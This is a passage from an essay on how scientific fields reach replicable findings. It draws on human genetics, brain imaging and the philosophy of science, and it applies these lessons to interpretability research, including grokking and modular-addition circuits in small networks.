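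The team repeated important tests on several Claude models, but the same company trained them all. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, using their own version of the lens and new test questions.

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak effect in the expected direction |
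| Keeping a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Visible, but less clear than in Claude |
| Unspoken concepts in multilingual questions | Replicated |
| Questions with an unspoken intermediate fact | Inconclusive |
| Planning a rhyme | Not replicated |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. That seems right for the claim that a model holds readable concepts that influence its output, but it is too generous for the claim about reasoning in several steps, such as the spider question requires. On such questions, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the unspoken fact. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris, so swapping "France" might change the answer only because its representation resembles that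 of "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues had ruled this out in Claude by showing that swapping the unspoken fact takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer.

The failures on rhymes and arithmetic are hard to interpret because, as Nanda says, his team may have made a mistake or Qwen may be less capable. A positive control would help. If another method showed that Qwen plans its rhymes in advance and the lens still missed the plan, the failure would count against the lens. Without that control, the lens may have found no plan because Qwen doesn't make one.

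A Hugging Face article, *J-Space*, also reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that other people can run the method but adds little evidence for the broader claim. More replications should be easy, since Nanda's team found that a lens built from 25 short prompts was good enough for its tests, and building a lens from four prompts for a model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight processors. The most useful next test would apply settings fixed in advance to another developer's model, using questions for which the representations of the unspoken step and the final answer are unrelated.

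## How human genetics moved from unreliable to reliable findings

Human genetics is the best evidence that a field can recover from a poor record. In the 1990s and early 2000s, geneticists published thousands of associations between individual genes and common diseases, and most failed to replicate. From about 2007, they searched for genes differently, recruited far more people and tried to agree on what should count as a replication. Their findings became much more reliable but explained less about disease than many people had hoped.

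### One plausible gene at a time

Human DNA differs from person to person at millions of places. Geneticists call each of these places a *variant*, and a person usually has two copies of it, one from each parent. In a candidate-gene study, a researcher chooses a gene that could plausibly affect a disease, reads one variant in that gene for a few hundred people, and checks whether one version of the variant is more common among those with the disease.

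The serotonin transporter gene was the most studied candidate gene for depression. Serotonin carries signals between nerve cells, and researchers thought it was important in depression. The gene has a variant with a short and a long version, which laboratories could easily tell apart. Early studies linked this variant to depression, but later ones contradicted them. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation, reporting that stressful events increased the risk of depression more in people with the short version.

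That paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018, according to *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border and colleagues, 2019). Many researchers began to look for genes whose effects depended on a person's circumstances. The idea was reasonable, but it made a false hypothesis harder to reject, because someone who found nothing could try another kind of stress or another definition of depression.

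Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 of these gene–environment studies, published between 2000 and 2009, with a median of 345 participants. Of the new findings, 96% were significant, compared with 27% of the replication attempts. The replications that found no effect also had larger samples than those that found one, the opposite of what one would expect if the effects were real.

### Why a few hundred people were not enough

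In a later study of about 480,000 people, the variant most strongly associated with depression had an odds ratio of 1.044 for each copy of the riskier version. For someone with a 10% risk, one more copy would raise it to about 10.4%.

A study would need about 34,100 people to have 80% power to detect that effect at the 5% threshold. A study of 345 people has about 6% power, barely above the 5% false-positive rate, so a positive result multiplies the odds that the association is real by only about 1.2. If the odds were 0.1 before the study, about 89% of positive findings will be false, even without bias.

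A study of 345 people could reach significance only if it measured an odds ratio of about 1.35 or more, or a protective effect of similar strength. A researcher who got a significant result for a real variant would therefore have greatly overestimated its effect, an extreme case of the winner's curse.

Differences in ancestry also biased results. Suppose a version of a gene is more common in people whose ancestors came from one region, and a hospital recruits most of its patients from that group but its healthy volunteers from another. The version will look like a cause of the disease even if it has no effect on the disease. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the false association more statistically significant.

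Combining the small studies didn't settle whether the short and long versions of the serotonin transporter gene are associated with depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) lists five meta-analyses of these versions. Three found a significant association and two did not. The largest odds ratio, 1.20, came from the meta-analysis with the fewest patients.

### Eighteen favourite genes in very large samples

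Border and colleagues identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They preregistered their analyses and tested the genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they could also test the variant that earlier researchers had favoured.

They looked at several definitions of depression, including diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and at circumstances such as childhood abuse and poverty. They set a lenient threshold for significance, correcting for the number of variants (16) but not for the many tests of each one. None of the variants had an effect that depended on circumstances. One, in the gene COMT, had a tiny association with current severity, which is unsurprising among more than 120 tests of direct effects. The serotonin transporter variant had no detectable effect, alone or in combination with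 stress.

The study's measurements could detect a real influence on depression, although defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. As a positive control, the same data showed that childhood abuse multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66. The team also simulated much worse data, in which a coin toss decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma. Even then, the study would almost certainly have detected any effect large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have an even chance of finding it.

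The gene DRD2 was a partial exception, since variation across it was associated with depression in one of the two main datasets but not in the other. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Researchers had chosen them for sensible biological reasons, but those reasons had not raised the prior odds of a real association noticeably above those for randomly chosen genes.

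Small studies of this kind still appear. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment* (2026) searched for such interactions in 749 people, 99 of whom had depression, and reported many. In a second sample of 509 people, almost none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Unlike in the candidate-gene era, the researchers tried to replicate their findings and reported that most failed.

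### Searching the whole genome

In a genome-wide association study, researchers collect DNA from people with and without a disease and use a chip to read several hundred thousand variants in each person, rather than choosing a gene in advance. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so one variant can stand in for others nearby, and researchers don't need to read them all. Visscher, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Five Years of GWAS Discovery*, note that about 500,000 well-chosen variants represent most of the common variation in non-African populations, which includes more than 10 million common variants.

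The researchers then discard unreliable readings, since a measurement error that mostly affects patients' samples would look like an association. They also adjust for ancestry, which they can estimate from the same DNA. Next they test every variant in the same way, keep those that pass a very strict significance threshold, and test those again in new people.

The usual threshold comes from the Bonferroni correction. Researchers may test several million variants, but neighbouring ones carry much the same information, so geneticists treat the search as about a million independent tests. At the 5% threshold, about 50,000 of these would pass by chance, so researchers instead require

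p < 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

Tightening the significance threshold from 5% to 5 × 10⁻⁸ reduces the number of chance findings by a factor of a million but requires a sample only about five times as large. The sample needed is proportional to (a + b)², where a depends on the threshold and b on the statistical power. For 80% power, b is 0.84. At the 5% threshold a is 1.96, and at 5 × 10⁻⁸ it is 5.45, so the sample must be (6.29/2.80)², or about five, times as large. Detecting the depression variant would take about 172,000 people instead of 34,100.

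Ioannidis's hypothetical search for schizophrenia variants found about 5,000 false ones alongside six real ones. Under the stricter threshold, a search with enough people to keep the power unchanged would still find the six real variants, but only one in 200 such searches would produce a false one.

In the earlier calculations, tightening the threshold barely helped a field with a lot of bias. It helped genetics much more because genome-wide studies also tested every variant in the same way, so researchers could not pick a gene after seeing the results and present it as the original hypothesis. But the threshold does not protect against faulty measurements or differences in ancestry, which can produce extremely small p-values, so geneticists needed replication to catch those errors.

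### Agreeing on what counts as a replication

Geneticists had often disagreed about whether a finding had replicated. For example, a study of Irish families linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia, and other European studies then reported confirmation of the link. But the studies linked different versions of the gene to higher risk, so it was unclear whether they supported the same claim.

Two US research institutes, one for cancer and one for the human genome, convened a working group to deal with such disputes. The group published its conclusions in 2007 as *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*. It said that a replication should study the same or a very similar trait, at first in a comparable population. Researchers should distinguish testing the original variant, or one that people almost always inherit with it, from searching for other variants nearby. They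 could count an association with a different variant as a replication only if they showed that differences in inheritance patterns between the two populations explained both results.

A negative result had to meet the same standards and come from a study with enough statistical power to detect the original effect. Failure to replicate a finding in a population with different ancestry did not necessarily refute it. The group urged journals to publish well-conducted negative studies and suggested that journals publishing a first scan invite follow-ups within about three to nine months.

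The group also encouraged research teams to pool their samples in consortia. Pooling gave small studies enough power and let researchers check whether an association held in several populations. The group considered a replication within the first paper desirable but not essential, as long as researchers stressed that an unreplicated finding was preliminary. Researchers could share detailed data through dbGaP, a public archive that many studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health were to use.

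The group declined to set a single significance threshold for every situation, and it allowed weaker replication requirements for rare diseases or urgent public health matters. Even so, its rules made it harder to rescue a failed claim by changing the trait, the variant or the population.

### Evidence that findings became more reliable

By August 2008, genome-wide studies had strongly supported (p below 10⁻⁷) only 41 associations with genes or regions that researchers had already proposed, out of a literature that was growing by more than 7,000 articles a year. Most of these 41 had large effects. For diseases and other yes-or-no outcomes, the median odds ratio was 2.91 for the previously proposed associations and 1.30 for new discoveries. Candidate-gene research could find strong effects, such as that of the gene APOE on Alzheimer's disease. The early genome-wide studies were too small to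 confirm many weak effects, so a candidate's absence from their results did not prove it false.

Replication rates provide a more direct test. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) examined 332 genome-wide papers on measurable traits such as height. The 100 papers that reported enough information for the analysis had tried to replicate 1,652 separate associations. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, 1,498 should have replicated. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888, but only 793 replicated.

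Palmer and Pe'er traced the remaining gap to two problems. Some teams had looked for the association in people of different ancestry. Others had reported the size of their whole replication sample, even though they had data on some variants for only part of it. In the 39 papers without either problem, the predicted number of replications was 458 out of 707, and the actual number was 457.

That agreement is impressive, but the 39 papers are only 12% of the 332, and authors who report their samples properly may be more careful in other ways. Even Palmer, who cared about the problem, had worked on seven of the papers that lacked sample details, according to Columbia University's *Genome-wide association studies, minus the Winner’s Curse, are shown to be reliable* (2017). The replications also came from the same papers as the discoveries, so they were not fully independent.

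Across all 100 papers, 48% of the associations replicated, almost the same as the share of social science papers that replicated in SCORE. But a 48% rate means something different when researchers can predict roughly how many associations will replicate. In another example, Border and colleagues took the 16 variants most strongly associated with depression in one large dataset and tested them in another. Three replicated. They had expected between two and seven, because the effects were so small that the median power was 14%.

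Evidence for a real association should also get stronger as samples grow. *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) shows this for the region of DNA whose common variants are most strongly associated with schizophrenia.

| Year | Approximate number of people | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
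| 2011 | 52,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2014 | 150,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ |

The first result only just passed the threshold. A false positive would have faded as the researchers added people, but this result became far more certain. It is a single example, chosen because it is the strongest, and the three results aren't independent if the later samples include the earlier participants. Duncan and colleagues say that evidence usually strengthens in this way in large genome-wide studies, whereas evidence for candidate genes became less clear as studies accumulated.

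The results also predict something about people who weren't in the original study. Researchers calculate a polygenic score by adding up small effects across the genome:

score = sum over variants of (copies of the riskier version × estimated effect of each copy)

Researchers can calculate a polygenic score from the DNA of someone who was not in the original study, without knowing whether that person has the disease. Duncan and colleagues stress that these scores explain little of the variation between people and cannot diagnose anyone. But hundreds of studies have found that people with higher scores tend to have more of the trait, which would not happen if the underlying associations were mostly false.

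Genome-wide searches also needed large samples to produce reliable findings. In 2014, Flint and Kendler reviewed nine genome-wide studies of depression, the largest with 9,240 patients, and concluded that none had robustly identified a variant. They thought that an association reported by one study, which had initially searched only 719 people, was probably false. By 2018, a study with more than 135,000 patients had found 44 regions of the genome associated with depression. Duncan and her colleagues wrote that the newer results should entirely replace a candidate-gene study of depression she had published in 2009.

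The successes also show how a field can be too pessimistic. Geneticists needed larger studies for depression, but McClellan and King, quoted by Visscher and colleagues, had argued in 2010 that larger studies were not the answer. They also argued that if common variants influenced common diseases, geneticists would already have found many of them. In *Benefits and limitations of genome-wide association studies*, Tam, Patel and colleagues (2019) counted 52,415 associations between variants and traits as of January 2019.

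### What remained hard

A reliable association between a variant and a disease does not show that the variant causes the disease. The variant on the chip is usually correlated with others nearby, any of which might affect the disease. Visscher and colleagues point out that putting the suspected variant into a cell or an animal and seeing a relevant change still doesn't prove that it causes the disease in people.

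The mechanism is often unclear too. In the 128 regions that geneticists had linked to schizophrenia by 2014, only about 1% of the associated variants were in the parts of genes that code for proteins, where researchers had most expected to find them. The results included DRD2, the gene for a receptor that all effective antipsychotic drugs target, but the DRD2 variant that candidate-gene researchers had often studied was not associated with the disease.

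Associations can also weaken or disappear in people of different ancestry. A variant on the chip may track the causal variant well in Europeans but poorly in West Africans, because they inherit different combinations of neighbouring variants. In 13 papers that looked for replication across ancestries, Palmer and Pe'er found that the associations most likely to replicate did so less often than expected. About 88% of the participants in the papers they analysed had European ancestry, compared with about 13% of the world's population. These failures can be informative, as when comparing populations helped researchers narrow down the region around TCF7L2, a gene linked to diabetes.

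### What made the change possible

Genotyping chips let every laboratory take the same measurements cheaply. A variant is at the same place in everyone's DNA, so consortia could combine results from many countries. Geneticists used HapMap, a public map of common variation, to choose which variants to put on the chips, and biobanks supplied large numbers of samples. Because geneticists could count the variants, they knew how many hypotheses they were testing. Funders convened the working group on replication and built the data archive.

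These changes happened at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Brain imaging is a useful comparison because its researchers faced a similar problem, but their measurements were much more expensive.

In a brain-wide association study, researchers look for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their mental abilities or symptoms. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) analysed scans from about 50,000 people, whereas the median imaging study had about 25. In a carefully processed sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a feature of the brain and a psychological measure was 0.01. Only the strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

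With 25 people, chance could shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two teams could easily reach opposite conclusions. Only about 5% of significant findings replicated with fewer than 500 people, and 25% with nearly 2,000. Correcting for the number of tests made replication even less likely, because the studies then missed nearly all the real effects. Marek and colleagues calculated that researchers would need about 9,500 people to have 80% power to detect the strongest 1% of associations after correction. Scanning each person for an hour, at around $1,000 an hour, would cost $9.5 million.

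Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that this requirement doesn't apply to every method. A multivariate study combines many features of the brain into one prediction instead of testing them separately. Marek and colleagues had tested some of these models on the same people they used to train them, which made the original effects look too large. Spisak and colleagues showed that this procedure gave a correlation of about 0.5 even after they shuffled the outcomes so that there was nothing to predict. When they tested each model on people who weren't in its training data, the inflation disappeared.

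With a different prediction method, between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six characteristics tested. However, the data were unusually good, and one of the five was age, which is easier to predict than most psychological traits. Later work has also found that the number of people needed depends on what researchers measure. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025) reports that 21 of 58 characteristics gave replicable results with no more than 425 people in the discovery sample. Stable traits did better than temporary states.

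Researchers can also improve studies without recruiting more people. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, recommend scanning each person for longer. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, point to better study design. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (2025) argues that Marek and colleagues' way of estimating replicability was biased. The figure of 9,500 is therefore less certain than the general finding that most links between single brain features and psychological traits are too weak for small studies to detect.

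Small studies can be adequate when researchers change something and measure its effect within the same person. Spisak and colleagues cite brain-based models that were trained on as few as 20 people and predicted temporary states, such as pain, in more than 600 others from 20 independent studies.

### Which of these conditions interpretability has

Most interpretability experiments are more like a study of pain within one person than a search for differences between thousands of people. A researcher who ablates an attention head can measure a large effect directly, so they don't need 9,500 networks to learn whether the head matters in one of them. Researchers would need many more networks to make claims about language models in general, or about why some models behave differently from others.

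Measurements are cheaper in interpretability than in brain imaging, and researchers can easily share open models and code. They can also intervene on models far more freely than geneticists can on people. This gives them a better chance of finding causes, although redundant components can still mislead them.

Researchers who study the components of AI models lack a common unit. A genetic variant has the same position in everyone, but the fifth attention head in one model's ninth layer has no fixed counterpart in another model. Trott found that this is true even when the two models differ only in their random starting values. Before researchers can pool results, they have to decide which components correspond, which gives them another chance to choose the answer they prefer.

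Hypotheses in interpretability are also harder to count than those in genetics. A researcher who tests one property of each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small can use a threshold of 0.05/144, or about 0.0003. But no similar list exists of every description someone might give of a head, or of every plausible circuit in a large model. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of valid explanations in a tiny network. A universal threshold like 5 × 10⁻⁸ would therefore mean little for circuits.

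The 2007 rules for replication would be easier to adapt to circuit research than the threshold. Circuit researchers seldom use the same ablation method, so funders or conferences could ask them to retest an important circuit with its original ablation and score before changing anything else. If a claim covers several models, researchers would also have to say in advance how they will identify the same component in each model.

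## How separate findings are combined into lasting knowledge

A list of replicated effects is reliable only for conditions like those researchers have already tested. To predict what happens elsewhere, they need an explanation that connects the effects. A baker could collect a hundred reliable tricks for making taller loaves and still not know what will happen if she combines two of them or switches to rye flour. If she also learns that yeast gives off gas and gluten traps it, she can predict that rye loaves will rise less, because rye forms little gluten. She can also see why a longer rest should eventually stop helping, once the yeast has used up its food.

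### Theories that researchers neither refute nor use

In 1978 the psychologist Paul Meehl complained that theories in much of psychology were neither refuted nor built upon, because researchers simply lost interest in them. He blamed weak predictions. In these areas almost everything people measure is slightly correlated with everything else, so a large enough study will nearly always find some difference between two groups. A theory that predicts only which group will score higher will be right about half the time even if it is worthless, so a correct prediction can at most double the odds that the theory is true. A correct prediction that a wrong theory would match only one time in twenty could multiply those odds by up to 20.

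*A Problem in Theory* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2019) argues that better statistics alone will not solve psychology's replication problem. Without a general theory, it argues, psychologists take their hypotheses from intuition and the assumptions of their own culture, and can't tell which results ought to surprise them. In physics, by contrast, when a 2011 experiment seemed to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light, most physicists suspected an error because the result contradicted relativity. The experimenters later found a loose cable. The general theory the paper proposes for psychology treats culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes, and uses mathematical models to work out when people should copy others.

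Other psychologists reply that reliable description has to come before theory. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argued in 2021 that psychology has too few robust findings to constrain its theories, and that researchers are often unsure what their questionnaires measure. In astronomy, by comparison, Kepler was able to reject a model of Mars's orbit only because Tycho Brahe's measurements were accurate enough to reveal its small errors. A plausible theory can also mislead researchers who lack good data, as happened with candidate genes for depression.

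Researchers who try to explain AI systems are having a similar argument. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate of 12% is too small to change the finding that most papers propose methods, but it makes the figure for definitions very uncertain.

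Moshkovitz and colleagues want explainability researchers to settle their definitions and tests before producing many more methods. Deep learning is a counterexample, since its methods came long before any theory of why they worked. They reply that deep-learning researchers could tell from rising scores which methods were better, while explainability researchers have no such signal. They mainly criticize explanations meant for users, and they exempt research into networks' inner workings that seeks scientific understanding. Researchers doing that work still need some way to tell whether their theories are improving.

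### Lakatos's test

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge whether scientists are right to keep a theory after it fails a test. Scientists seldom abandon a theory after a single failure, because they can change a secondary assumption instead. Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the revised theory made new predictions and some of them came true. He called such a research programme *progressive*. He called a programme *degenerating* if its revisions only explained failures that had already occurred.

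In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, a prediction astronomers could test. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later made another such prediction to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found the planet he proposed, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit.

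Revising the theory that nerves release chemicals also improved it, because the difference between winter and summer frogs predicted when Loewi's experiment would work. By contrast, researchers kept adding new kinds of stress to the serotonin transporter hypothesis, and the predicted interactions did not appear in very large samples. But Lakatos's test is easier to apply in hindsight. A degenerating programme can recover, so researchers can't use the test to decide exactly when to give up.

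### How small networks add on a clock

Few lines of work in interpretability are long enough for this test. One of the best is about small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to zero at a fixed limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers on a clock with 113 numbers. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. The network soon memorised the training sums but failed on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it improved sharply and got nearly all the test sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

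The team worked out that the network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs a and b, and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer c. Leaving aside how heavily the network weights each circle, the score for an answer is

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer. The frequency k is the number of times the numbers wind round the circle, and this network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two circles is close to zero, compared with 2 for the correct answer.

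When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance. They also tracked the mechanism during training and found that it had grown gradually while the test results were still poor. The test results improved suddenly as the network lost what it had memorised.

Varma and colleagues (2023) turned this account into a theory of grokking. Training penalises large weights, and memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, whereas the general method needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. They therefore predicted that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorising if its training continued on far fewer examples. They also predicted that a network trained on an intermediate number of examples would improve late and only partly.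 The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed both effects. These results are good evidence for the theory because it was not designed to explain them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks sometimes add numbers differently. They named Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles, but the Pizza averages the positions of the two inputs instead of adding their angles.

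On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies towards 3 o'clock. Every pair whose sum is 6 has its midpoint somewhere on the line from 3 o'clock to 9 o'clock, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers opposite each other, because the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

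The two methods therefore predict different scores. On each circle, the Pizza's score is the Clock's multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/n)|, where n is the number of positions on the clock. This factor shrinks as the inputs a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a 59-number clock, isolating one circle at a time. In a network whose attention was fixed to treat both inputs equally, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock.

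Later work also found the circles in Nanda's explanation, but only some of the networks added the angles. Changing a network's attention or width could switch it between this method and another, called Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel so that one could compensate for another's errors, and others did not use circles at all.

### From clocks to shuffled cards

Adding on a clock is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the same set. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, and a network can learn to identify the single shuffle equivalent to doing two in a row.

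*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one explanation for both tasks. Each operation corresponds to a matrix, a grid of numbers that rotates or reflects points in space. Multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combined effect. To check a possible answer, the network in effect undoes that answer and measures whether everything is back where it started. On a clock the matrices are simple rotations, so the Clock is a special case of this method.

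Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same task share a general method but differ in its details, so interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others. In their main network for five-card shuffles, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. But networks with different starting values used different families.

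Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and reached a different conclusion. They saw the same concentration on particular families of matrices, but found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a check of whether a shuffle was odd or even. They argued that it tracks individual cards.

Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles move the top card to the bottom. The first shuffle moves the top card to one of five positions, and the second moves the card in one of those positions to the bottom. The top card ends up at the bottom if the two positions match. The neuron can give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle and the opposite values for the second, so that the total is zero only when they match. Other neurons check other cards and positions, and together they identify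 the whole shuffle. Mathematicians call the sets of shuffles that share a value *cosets*.

Each neuron outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so it misses many of the mismatches. Stander and colleagues reasoned that the networks should do even better if negative totals counted as positive. They tested this and several other changes on 128 networks.

| Change to the network | Prediction | Average accuracy |
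|---|---|---|
| Swap the information stored for the two shuffles | Failure | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one shuffle's values | Failure | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | No change | 100% |
| Count negative totals as positive | Improvement | 100%, with more confidence in the right answers |

Few people would have expected the last result without this explanation.

### How the two explanations fitted together

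*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task and found that both explanations were partly right. For shuffles of four cards, a network can learn the four corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. Chughtai and colleagues had described the rotations, and Stander and colleagues where the corners go. Each team had found a real property of single neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

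The combined explanation also accounts for why networks learn one family of matrices for five-card shuffles much more often than another, although both work in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one. Because researchers already knew the pattern, this supports the explanation less strongly than a successful new prediction would.

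The team tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and compared it with the real one. If the ideal network scores the right answer at least 5 points above every other answer, and the differences between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The proof is useful only if it takes less work than trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

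The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and many of those networks lacked part of the structure that the explanation requires. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues admit that the way they turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

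### Whether the line of work is progressive

This line of work has been progressive by Lakatos's test. The Pizza algorithm predicted which sums would be hard for a network, and the coset explanation predicted that an odd change to the neurons would help. After each failure, researchers looked for what the algorithms had in common instead of inventing another named algorithm to fit the latest network.

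*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) combines the separate findings on the Clock and the Pizza by comparing both to an old result about remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although each remainder alone leaves several candidates. In the same way, neurons at one frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and neurons at other frequencies rule out most of the rest.

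This explanation predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks them at random, m frequencies are enough when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the size of the clock, ρ is the required chance of success, and δ is the lead that the right answer must have over every wrong one, as a share of the right answer's score. For a 90% chance of a 10% lead, six frequencies are enough for a 113-number clock, eight for one ten times as large, and nine for one a hundred times as large. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on clocks of widely different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n, as predicted. The prediction does not apply to networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, which use every frequency.

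The general explanation doesn't replace the specific ones, because someone who wants to know which sums a network will get wrong still has to know whether it uses the Pizza. About half of Wu and colleagues' networks still lack a good explanation, and all these networks are tiny and perform one task. There is some evidence that the ideas apply beyond such networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that three ordinary language models represent numbers on a helix and add them in a way that resembles the Clock.

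### Pooling results from many studies

Researchers combined these explanations by reasoning about mechanisms. When studies instead measure the same quantity, researchers can pool the results in a meta-analysis:

pooled effect = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each d is one study's effect size, and its weight w is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate. A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. If the true effect differs between studies, researchers use a version of the method that allows for those differences.

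Averaging reduces chance errors but leaves any bias that the studies share. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, the significant results averaged about 2.25 cm, although resting the dough added only 1 cm. A meta-analysis of 20 such results would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 2.6 cm. Any one of the studies would have left a reader unsure, but the combined interval excludes the true value, and adding more published studies would narrow it further around the wrong value.

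Meta-analyses can overstate effects when studies with nonsignificant results go unpublished. In 2020 Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with large preregistered replications of the same effects. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications. Statisticians can try to correct for missing studies, but they must make assumptions about why the studies are missing. Geneticists avoided much of the problem by forming consortia that pooled results for every variant, significant or not.

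Few interpretability results can yet be combined in a meta-analysis, because researchers seldom measure the same thing. Averaging faithfulness scores from different kinds of ablation would give a precise number with no clear meaning.

### Using methods with different weaknesses

Triangulation means testing a claim with several methods that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. If three friends test a baker's claim about bread in her oven, a hot shelf may mislead all of them. A better check would have one friend use an oven that heats evenly and another measure how much gas the dough traps before baking. If each of two methods has a 20% chance of supporting a false claim and their errors are unrelated, both will support it only 4% of the time. If they share a fault, the figure could still be 20%.

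In the work on shuffles, Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network in which the coset explanation could not be true, and found effects in the same direction. The success of the original interventions was therefore only weak evidence for that explanation, although failure would have been strong evidence against it. Proofs have the opposite weakness, because a poor guarantee may only mean that the researchers translated the explanation badly, while a good one strongly supports it. An explanation supported by both an intervention and a proof deserves more confidence than one supported by two similar interventions.

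To avoid reporting only the methods that agree, researchers should name them, and the likely fault of each, before they see the results.

### Shared networks, code and test cases

The dispute over shuffles was unusually easy to resolve because everyone worked on the same problem. Chughtai and colleagues published their code. Stander and colleagues used the same architecture and task, as did Wu and colleagues. Nobody could blame the disagreement on a different network, so they had to look for its cause in their interpretations.

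Shared materials also save work. The Pythia language models, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, come in several sizes, with 154 saved versions from each model's training. A researcher can use these versions to study how a mechanism develops without paying to train a model.

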